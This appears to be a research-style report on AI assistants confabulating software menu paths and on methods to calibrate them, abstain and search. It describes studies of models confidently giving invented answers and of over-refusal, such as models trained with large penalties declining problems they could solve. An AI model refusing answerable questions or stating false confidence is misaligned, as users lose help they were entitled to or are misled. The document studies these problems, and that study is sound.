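The test should separately count withdrawals that came with another false path, since neither recall nor precision measures these. If 31 of the 83 withdrawals did, then 37% of them sent the user on a second useless search. The test should also count cases in which an assistant returns to a false path it has withdrawn. *HalluHard* similarly counts incorrect references from the first turn that reappear later. Some of the wrong paths in the test should be for functions the product lacks, since any new location the assistant gives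 would then also be false.

Some replies, such as a question about the user's version, neither withdraw the path nor insist on it, and these need their own category. Testers should also ask some questions again without objecting, because the answer may change by chance.

Every assistant has to face the same number of objections. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on a study backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model gave up accurate answers after users pushed back. If most assistants eventually give way, repeating objections until they do would reveal little about how they differ. A single objection is also closer to what a user who can't find a button would say.

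### How precise would the results be?

Suppose an assistant confabulates on 20% of 200 questions, with one answer to each. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.055

The true rate for questions of this kind is therefore probably between about 14.5% and 25.5%. For one group of 40 questions, the margin at the same rate is about 12 points, so a test of that size can detect a large difference between common and non-existent settings but not a small one. In the objection example, the 70% withdrawal rate for right paths has a margin of about 13 points.

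Asking each question five times gives 1,000 answers, but they are worth fewer than 1,000 separate questions, because a model that invents a path once will often invent it again. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question and m is the number of runs, the effective number of questions is:

effective n = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.7, the 1,000 answers are worth about 1,000/3.8, or 263, independent answers, and the margin of error falls only from 5.5 points to 4.8. Treating all 1,000 as independent would give a margin of 2.5 points, which is far too small. Asking new questions is a better way to make the rate more precise than repeating the same ones.

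The second part of the test may also need more questions. At a confabulation rate of 20%, 200 questions produce only about 40 wrong paths, so finding 50 would take about 250 questions, or more if the rate is lower.

### What can spoil the test

Published questions can end up in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on law and ethics questions fell by 19.8 points when the wording changed, which suggests that models had memorised some of the originals. Testers should keep some questions private, reword the public ones and replace them regularly. Invented settings are especially vulnerable, because once the list is online, an assistant with search can look up which settings are fake. Jung and Gonen plan to release both their invented terms and the program that generates them, so that other researchers could make new ones.

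Two people using the same version of a program may still see different menus. Companies often release a change in a staged rollout, first to a small share of users and then to the rest over days or weeks. They may also leave out a setting in some countries, and menus can differ by account type. In a narrow window, a program may fold several buttons into one menu. The tester's own screen is therefore a poor guide to what an assistant could reasonably be expected to know. Testers can check each answer on several accounts and in at least two regions. If the menus differ, they can drop the question or move it to the group of questions that don't state the version.

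An assistant's instructions can also distort the comparison. Anthropic tells Claude to decline questions about how to use the Claude app, so including them would test the effect of that rule rather than what the model knows. The same model may behave differently when a tester uses it through an API without those instructions. Testers should therefore report the product, model, date and search setting, along with the build of the software they asked about.

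## Can a model be taught to admit that it does not know?

It is easy to teach a model to say "I don't know", but much harder to teach it to say so mainly when its answer would have been wrong. Developers can try to do this through the assistant's instructions, by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on examples of admitted ignorance, or through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that receive the most reward. All three methods have reduced wrong answers in some experiments, but the models usually gave fewer right answers too. The experiments used trivia, mathematics and other general questions, so applying their results to menu paths is an inference.

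### Stating the stakes in the prompt

Changing the instructions is the easiest method because it doesn't require retraining the model. But simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain has unpredictable effects. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

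I-CALM itself is a more elaborate prompt. It asks the model to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and it lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. It also announces payoffs: 1 point for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". These points exist only in the prompt and don't train the model, but they imply a confidence threshold. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected payoff of:

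p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is more than the 0.4 for abstaining when p is above 0.7.

The table gives each outcome as a share of all questions, calculated from the published coverage and error rates.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" if uncertain | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% |
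| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" if uncertain | 48% | 23% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 31% | 66% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" if uncertain | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 22% | 23% | 55% |

I-CALM reduced GPT-5 mini's wrong answers by 32 points and its right answers by 9 points, compared with the question alone. For Gemini, the one-line instruction worked about as well as the long prompt.

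The researchers also asked for a best guess after every abstention, which let them check whether the models were declining the right questions. They measured this as the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. On average, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher than the best alternative, which ranked the answers by stated confidence and showed only the top ones. But that figure averages an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, a 16% gain for Gemini and a 78% gain for Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three.

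With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those answers wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for a confidence rating, it answered only 25%, so having to rate an answer seems to keep a model from declining too often.

However, the models don't calculate with the payoffs. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini scored about 0.34 points per question by the prompt's own rules, less than the 0.4 it would have scored by always abstaining. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but about 42% of its answers were wrong at both penalties. When they raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, more than any answer could earn, it still gave 68% of the answers it could get right. The payoffs seem to work as a hint that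 abstaining is welcome, and a developer can't use them to set an exact threshold.

A model trained to say "I don't know" may also do so only when the prompt tells it to. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without the instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The paper recommends that developers put such an instruction in the assistant's system prompt. This matters for menu questions because users rarely add the instruction themselves.

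### Training on examples of "I don't know"

Fine-tuning is meant to make the habit of admitting uncertainty part of the model. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early method, first has the model answer every question in a training set. It then adds "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model's answer matched it, and "I am unsure" if not, and fine-tunes the model on the results. An example about Notepad's font setting might read "Open Edit, then Font. I am unsure." It includes the correct path, but it teaches the model to express doubt about answers of that kind.

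Zhang and colleagues ranked each model's answers by confidence and measured how well right answers ranked above wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On subjects left out of training, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4 on multiple-choice questions with this method, compared with 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. On short factual questions, the scores were 77.3 and 64.1. The smaller LLaMA-7B scored lower on the factual questions with the method (74.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1). These models are now very old, but later work still uses the method as a baseline.

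The examples have to match what the particular model knows. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to give the reference answer whether or not it has learned the fact, which in effect trains it to guess. Suppose model A knows 70 of 100 menu paths and model B knows only 40 of those 70. If a developer labelled the examples by A's results and trained B on them, B would learn to sound sure of 30 paths it doesn't know. Training A on B's labels would teach A to doubt those 30 paths, even though it knows them. A published collection of "I don't know" examples therefore can't suit every model. If the assistant can consult help pages, the labels should reflect what it can answer with them. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) sets its labels this way.

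A single attempt is also a noisy way to find out what a model knows. A path that the model gets right 40% of the time has a 40% chance of being labelled "I am sure". Zhang and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and labelled it unsure on the half of the questions where its answers disagreed most. This generally worked better than comparing one answer with the reference, but a model that knew 90% of the answers would still be labelled unsure on half the questions.

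*TIAR* (2026) shows which of six kinds of question from AbstentionBench remain difficult for Llama 3.1 8B after R-Tuning.

| Why the model should abstain | Share of such questions it declined | Share of its abstentions that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 96% | 88% |
| The question doesn't make clear what is meant | 91% | 76% |
| The answer is a matter of opinion | 68% | 84% |
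| The answer may be out of date | 66% | 74% |
| A necessary detail is missing | 61% | 99% |
| The question rests on a false premise | 46% | 73% |

The last three are the closest to menu questions. An answer goes out of date when a setting moves, a question that omits the version number lacks a necessary detail, and a question about a setting that doesn't exist has a false premise. The model did worst on questions with false premises, declining to answer fewer than half of them.

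Fine-tuning may also fail on the most plausible invented answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on familiar associations with the subject from those that don't. The researchers trained models to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced false answers without such associations, and to keep answering 1,000 that the models got right. The models then refused only 28% of the questions that had produced false answers based on familiar associations. Training directly on those errors raised the rate only to 33%, apparently because the internal patterns behind them vary too much between subjects. An invented menu path such as "Open Help, then Report a Problem" is probably this kind of error, since so many apps have such an item.

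### How over-refusal arises

A model over-refuses when it declines questions it could have answered correctly. Fine-tuning can cause this because repeating the same short refusal is easier to learn than judging which questions call for it. Mislabelled examples make the problem worse. If a model knows a menu path but got it wrong when the researchers checked, training teaches it to withhold that path and perhaps similar ones.

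*Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared several ways of fitting training answers to a model's knowledge, using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable test questions, including some about invented concepts. The version that refused most often caught the most unanswerable questions, but a larger share of its refusals were mistakes than for any other version.

Safety training can add to over-refusal, because it also teaches a model to decline. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer. Models that learned the safety refusals first gave substantially fewer correct answers, while the reverse order preserved correct answers. The paper suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it less willing to respond in general. A developer who adds "I don't know"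 examples to an assistant that has already had safety training uses the worse order.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't have to label in advance what the model knows, because the reward depends on whether each attempt succeeds. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, then subtracted the squared gap between q and the outcome:

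reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The squared term (q − p)² can't be negative, so the expected reward is highest when that term is zero, that is, when q = p. The best confidence to state is therefore the true probability of being right. The expected reward is then p², which grows as p grows, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

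Suppose one menu path has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 25% chance. Giving the first path with 60% confidence has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for giving it with 90% confidence. The expected reward for giving the second path is at most about 0.06.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model earned only the negative Brier score, an answer with an accurate 60% confidence would have an expected reward of −0.24, while an absurd path with 0% confidence would earn zero, the highest possible score. A model could then do best by being wrong on purpose. The same problem would return if the reward kept both parts but replaced the squared gap with the logarithmic penalty that forecasters also use. At 60% confidence, the expected reward would be about −0.07, still less than the zero for a deliberate error.

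Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares the original model with versions trained on the two rewards.

| | Original model | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with confidence |
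|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error (ECE), HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, six other question sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error (ECE), six other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other sets | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. With the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere. You would expect this from a model whose stated confidence is almost 100% for every answer.

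The improvement was smaller on other questions, where confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples of analysing uncertainty. On other subjects, this gave the best calibration but reduced accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%.

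The derivation shows what the reward encourages, but the model still has to learn to estimate p. The reward also doesn't teach the model to abstain. An honest guess never has a negative expected reward, so the model is encouraged to answer even when it states a confidence of 5%. A developer would have to choose a confidence cut-off below which the assistant says it doesn't know.

### Penalties for wrong answers

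Developers can instead train a model with the scoring that some tests use, in which a wrong answer loses points and "I don't know" scores zero. *Honesty over Accuracy* calls this reinforced hesitation. In theory, the penalty sets how confident the model must be before it answers, but in practice a model can learn to answer every question or none.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) demonstrates this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on school mathematics problems. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. For a model that treats all problems alike, answering and abstaining are equally good when the penalty is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. The researchers trained the model with penalties above and below that value.

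| Penalty for a wrong answer | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which a selective model would have kept answering. This probably happened because an average attempt earned about −2.1 points, less than abstaining, so the model learned to abstain before it learned to tell easy problems from hard ones. Once it had stopped answering, it no longer earned rewards that could have taught it to start again.

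Smaller incentives can work better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from reinforcement learning in the larger Qwen3-14B. The researchers trained twelve versions, nine with a reward that depended on the threshold stated in the prompt and three controls with a fixed threshold in the reward. Each version was trained on only 504 questions, so more training might have helped.

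A separate selector worked better. It was a copy of the model, trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers to trivia questions to judge whether a proposed answer is right. An answer reached the user only if the selector's estimate was above the threshold. The alternative was to use the original model's own P(True), adjusted for calibration, instead of the selector's estimate.

| TriviaQA, average over two thresholds | Model's own P(True) | Trained selector |
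|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Share of those answers that were wrong | 23.0% | 14.5% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | about 16% | about 26% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | about 5% | about 4% |

The selector gave users many more right answers without adding wrong ones. It can reject answers but not improve them, and it requires a second calculation for each one. On a different set of questions, it scored lower than a program that always abstains.

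### Does reasoning training still reduce abstention?

In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason tended to make them worse at abstaining. Results from Damani and colleagues suggest that the reward used in training is the main cause. Replacing a right-or-wrong reward with the new one cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.09. Asking the models to analyse their uncertainty before stating their confidence helped less, lowering the error from 0.37 to 0.34 with the right-or-wrong reward and from 0.09 to 0.03 with the new one.

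Several groups have since trained reasoning models to abstain. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, report that ordinary reinforcement learning can encourage a model to invent missing information. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model both for declining unanswerable questions and for identifying what was missing. For a menu question, that would mean saying that the answer depends on the user's software version. The model became competitive with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on unanswerable questions and still did well on answerable ones. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abandon its reasoning partway through for a fixed reward, and developers can change how often it abstains by changing that reward.

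The 2025 finding therefore describes a common effect of one kind of training and doesn't apply to every reasoning model. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both reasoning models, but GPT-5-mini abstained far more often on SimpleQA. It is unclear whether the effect persists in the strongest models of late 2026. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after reasoning training, which outsiders can't do when a company releases only the finished version.

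### What the laboratories report

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The cards have no common measure of abstention, so the figures are hard to compare across companies.

The most detailed figures for a recent Claude model are from April 2026, when Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model scored best of the Claude models tested on nearly every honesty measure. On 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions, it was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%. If the rest of its answers were wrong, it answered 27% of the questions incorrectly, or 31% of those it answered.

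Later cards don't show steady progress. In July, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer that it was unsure about. On 1 September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without access to sources. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, at least half of the additional answers were wrong.

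The newest card, from November, covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card, which calls the model "poorly calibrated" about how new a scientific idea is and which technical details matter. Those judgements are harder than knowing where a setting is, but this example shows that a model can lead a ranking of factual knowledge and still judge its own work poorly in another field.

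OpenAI has reported errors in a different way. According to Aigazine, its card for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025 that newer ones have since replaced, gives these error rates on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations:

| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
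| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The second column is higher because a response can contain many claims. It is also more relevant to someone following a menu path, since one false step can make the path fail. An AI model with web access did the grading. The rates are far below those on SimpleQA, probably because ordinary conversations contain easier questions. The rates don't show how often the models abstained, so a model could have improved either by learning more or by declining to answer more often.

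The best available comparison for Google's current models is the independent Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon share the lowest hallucination rate. But *Behold Mythos!* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it came first in accuracy and in the overall index but only 15th in avoiding hallucination. Developers can evidently build models that abstain well, but the most knowledgeable models don't always do so.

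### Do the gains carry over to software questions?

No published study appears to have trained a model to abstain on general questions and then tested it on menu paths. The closest evidence, from models trained on one subject and tested on another, is mixed.

Damani and colleagues trained their model on HotpotQA and improved its calibration on six other question sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Zhang and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on five kinds of task became better at ranking its answers on a sixth. Both results suggest that models learn something about uncertainty that isn't tied to one subject.

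Terven and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a much smaller change of subject. They applied their selector, trained and calibrated on TriviaQA, to NQ-Open, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google. It did better than the model's own P(True) but worse than always abstaining, because the share of correct answers among those it let through was too low for the thresholds they had set. Since a selector can fail when moved from one set of general questions to another, a developer shouldn't assume that one will work on the menus of an accounting program.

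Menu questions also have features that these experiments mostly lack. The product's name is often familiar even when the setting is obscure, and menu conventions make false paths sound plausible. Refusal training was weakest in such cases. For some questions, the most useful reply is that the function doesn't exist, but neither I-CALM nor the selector was tested on questions without an answer.

A developer could avoid relying on transfer by training on menu questions directly. The R-Tuning procedure would work with any set of menu questions that has a verified answer key, and the calibrated reward needs only a program that checks whether a path is right. Both would need fresh data as the software changed, because a model trained to give the old path confidently will still do so after a company moves the setting.

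## What should an assistant do when it is unsure of a path?

An assistant will be unsure of some menu paths however its developer trains it, because companies keep moving settings after training ends. It can give its best guess, with or without a warning. It can also ask which version the user has, look the path up, ask to see the screen, or decline to answer. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how much time a wrong path wastes, and how long the alternatives take.

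### Comparing the costs

Suppose a wrong path costs the user 10 minutes and a lookup costs 1 minute. If the assistant's path has probability p of being right, giving it without a warning has an expected cost of:

10 × (1 − p) minutes

Suppose a wrong menu path wastes 10 minutes of the user's time and looking up the path takes 1 minute. At 70% confidence, answering without checking wastes 3 minutes on average, so the assistant should look the path up. At 95%, it wastes half a minute on average, so the assistant should just answer. The two options take the same time on average at 90%.

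This assumes that a lookup always finds the right path. If the path is still wrong 5% of the time after a lookup, looking it up takes an average of 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 minutes, including the time lost to wrong paths, and the break-even point falls to 85%. With these numbers, a lookup is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a wrong path by more than 10 percentage points. If a product's help pages were so poor that the assistant would still be wrong 25% of the time, looking up a path it was already 70% sure of would take an average of 3.5 minutes, compared with 3 minutes without the lookup.

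The table adds two other replies: giving the path with a warning, and abstaining. All the figures here are invented. A user who has been warned gives up on a wrong path after 4 minutes instead of 10, but hesitates for half a minute when the path is right. A user whose assistant abstains spends 3 minutes finding the answer elsewhere.

| Reply | Expected cost at 95% confidence | At 70% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
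| Path without a warning | 0.5 min | 3 min | 8 min |
| Path with a warning | 0.7 min | 1.6 min | 3.3 min |
| Abstention | 3 min | 3 min | 3 min |
| Lookup, wrong 5% of the time | 1.5 min | 1.5 min | 1.5 min |

When an assistant is 70% confident in a path, looking it up saves only a few seconds compared with giving it with a warning, so either is reasonable. An assistant without search should give the path without a warning above about 92% confidence, add a warning between 29% and 92%, and give no path below 29%.

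Higher stakes change the result. If a wrong path ends at a reset button and the user loses five hours of work, a plain answer at 95% confidence has an expected loss of 15 minutes. A lookup that cut the chance of error to 1% would reduce the expected loss to 4 minutes.

Asking for the version is most useful when the assistant knows the path in each version but not which version the user has. The user might take half a minute to answer, and the assistant would then give the right path. If the assistant doesn't know the path in any version, asking only delays a guess. If there are just two versions and it knows both paths, it can skip the question and give both, each labelled with its version.

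The calculation is only as accurate as the assistant's confidence. If the paths an assistant is 95% confident in are right only 70% of the time, the user loses an average of 3 minutes per path. The assistant would still never look them up, because it would estimate the loss at half a minute.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The latest version, dated 29 October 2026, rests on five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, changes in August included a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer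 guidance on false or unsupported premises, which should cover questions about settings that don't exist.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the example, these take 0, 0.5, 3, 4 and 10 minutes of the user's time, respectively. But the ranking alone doesn't determine when to hedge. If the user could find the path elsewhere in 1 minute instead of 3, the ranking would stay the same, but a hedged path would be better than no answer only above 86% confidence, instead of 29%.

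The same version advises a model to express uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". Some of its examples have close parallels in menu questions:

- One asks for the MD5 hash (a fixed string of characters computed from a text) of the word "hello". Many programming tutorials print this hash, so the model may give it from memory, as it might give the path to a phone's Wi-Fi settings. For "gremlin", the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes the hash. A wrong hash breaks the rule even with "I believe" in front of it.
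- When a user asks for Paraguay's population, the model should search the web, because the figure it learned in training is probably out of date. A setting that has moved raises the same problem.
- When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, state the assumption and offer to correct it. An assistant could likewise give the path for the latest version of a program and say which version that is.

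OpenAI also advises leaving out an uncertain detail if the answer doesn't need it. An assistant can therefore omit a button's colour, but it can't omit an uncertain label from the middle of a path.

Some of this wording may no longer apply, because the October 2026 version drops most of the detailed rules on style (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). But Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in both philosophy and practice. The Spec also describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI warns that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick, 2026).

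Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. It treats calibration as part of honesty, so Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also rejects help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way", calls deliberately vague answers that placate people "epistemic cowardice", and says Claude should never treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. Askell and colleagues too acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the document.

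Anthropic's standing instruction about the Claude app does not fit well with this, because it sends the user, rather than the model, to the help pages. In the example above, that would take the user 3 minutes, compared with 1.5 if Claude looked up the answer itself. OpenAI's general guidance, by contrast, is that the model should first try to fill a gap from the conversation, files or the web, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain.

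### Do models search when they need to?

Models that can search don't always do so at the right time. In 2025, Peilin Wu and colleagues studied models that alternate between reasoning and searching. One model could have skipped 27.7% of its searches because it already had the information. They also found cases where a model answered without a search it needed. The researchers linked both mistakes to models' uncertainty about the limits of their own knowledge.

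An assistant can search less without making more errors. In 2025, Cheng Qian and colleagues trained models to use tools, including search, only for steps that the models could not handle from memory. Tool use fell by 24%, and performance improved by more than 37%.

These studies used general questions and reasoning problems. For menu paths, the example suggests that searching too often is a smaller mistake than searching too rarely. An unnecessary lookup wastes a minute, while skipping a lookup takes 1.5 minutes longer than doing it at 70% confidence and 6.5 minutes longer at 20%.

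But a search can also make a model too willing to answer. In 2026, Roy Xie and colleagues reported that search generally made models more accurate on questions that had an answer and worse at abstaining on those that didn't. Models abstained more when the retrieved text included evidence against an answer. For a missing function, such evidence would exist only if someone had written that the product lacks it, which is rare.

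Jung and Gonen found the opposite effect with invented terms. A search for a missing setting is less likely to return no results than a search for an invented term, so menu questions are probably closer to the questions in Xie's study, although neither study included them.

### Why a lookup can still fail

The right page may not exist, or the search may not find it. In a study of "sufficient context", Hailey Joren and colleagues at Google tested what models do when the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer. Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of the questions when it had no retrieved text, and to 66.1% when the text was insufficient. Having some text apparently made the model more likely to answer. The model is old, but an assistant could easily make the same mistake with menus by finding a page about exporting reports and adapting it into a path for exporting invoices.

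A separate check could catch some of these errors. In the same study, a stronger model was right about 93% of the time when it judged whether a text was sufficient to answer a question. For a menu path, the assistant could use a stricter and simpler check and treat any label that doesn't appear in the retrieved page as a guess.

This check won't catch an outdated page, which contains every label in the old path. In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six models, including GPT-4o, documents with altered facts, and the models replaced their own correct answers with the incorrect ones more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to do this when the altered fact was implausible, but an old menu path is plausible because it used to be right. The assistant therefore needs to compare the page's date and product version with the user's, and to mention any mismatch.

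Assistants also misread or misreport pages that are correct and current. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union coordinated a study in which journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. News is a harder subject than a help page with numbered steps, and these assistants have since improved, so the figures don't apply to menu paths. But they suggest that a link under an answer is not enough to show that the page supports it. Khurana's results also suggest this, since GPT-4's instructions were only about two-thirds accurate even when it had the software's documentation.

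### What screenshots and computer use add

A screenshot shows the user's own copy of the product, whereas a help page describes the product in general. The screenshot can show the platform, the language and often the version, as well as whether an open menu contains a particular item. If the user has already opened Help and found no "Report a Problem", a screenshot of that menu is better evidence than the user's memory or the assistant's.

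Models used to struggle to find small controls on a screen. ScreenSpot-Pro, a 2025 test by Kaixin Li and colleagues, measures how well models locate controls in high-resolution screenshots of professional software, where the average target takes up only 0.07% of the image. The best model in the original paper found 18.9% of the targets. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 86% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which could run code to examine the image.

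A screenshot shows only what is open, so an assistant that can find a visible button must still recall or guess what the closed menus contain. Copilot could see Huculak's screen when it sent him to Notepad's View menu for the font setting. A guess may even be more convincing when the assistant can see the screen, because users may assume it read the path there.

An assistant with computer use can do better by operating the program itself. It can open the menu and check that the item is there before giving the path. It can also look through all the menus before telling the user that a function doesn't exist, although it may miss commands that appear only when the user has selected something. This lets the assistant search for the command instead of relying on memory, and current models are much better at operating software than those of 2025. GPT-5.4's results on real applications probably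 understate how well it can locate a command, because those tasks required finishing a whole job.

The agent may also take longer than a web search, and the screen may show private messages or files. Opening menus to read them is usually harmless, but switching a setting to see what happens is not, and a wrong click can also change something. A user who asks where a setting is hasn't asked the assistant to change it, and under the October 2025 Model Spec a model should get confirmation before any action that the request doesn't clearly imply.

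### How readers respond to hedges

A warning saves time only if it changes what the user does. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) measured how well people could judge a model's answers from its words. Participants read the model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short factual questions, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. They could not see the model's internal confidence.

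Participants who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' own probabilities were a better guide to which answers were right than participants' judgments were. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. This matches what Khurana's participants said about neat, step-by-step instructions.

The researchers then changed the wording to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers could use information about uncertainty, but the usual explanations left it out.

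In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. They still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

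Neither experiment involved menus, where a user can test the answer within a minute. A hedge may therefore deter people less from trying a path than from accepting a medical claim. Its main benefit would come later, when the item is missing and the user must decide whether to keep looking. Khurana's participants tended to blame themselves at that point. A warning would give users a reason to suspect the path is wrong instead, but nobody appears to have measured how much time this saves.

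### Putting the doubt in the right place

Users may learn to ignore hedges if every answer contains one. Developers also have commercial reasons to remove them. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and presented the change as a response to user feedback. Reducing both caveats and overly declarative phrasing makes sense if the removed caveats carried no information, but OpenAI published no figures to show this.

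The table illustrates the problem with 100 invented menu paths, 20 of which are wrong.

| What the assistant hedges | Wrong among hedged paths | Wrong among plain paths |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 paths | 20 of 100 (20%) | No plain paths |
| The 60 it is least sure of | 18 of 60 (30%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| The 20 it is least sure of | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

Users are right to ignore the assistant's hedges if it hedges every path. If it hedges only 20, the warnings are worth heeding, but six wrong paths have no warning.

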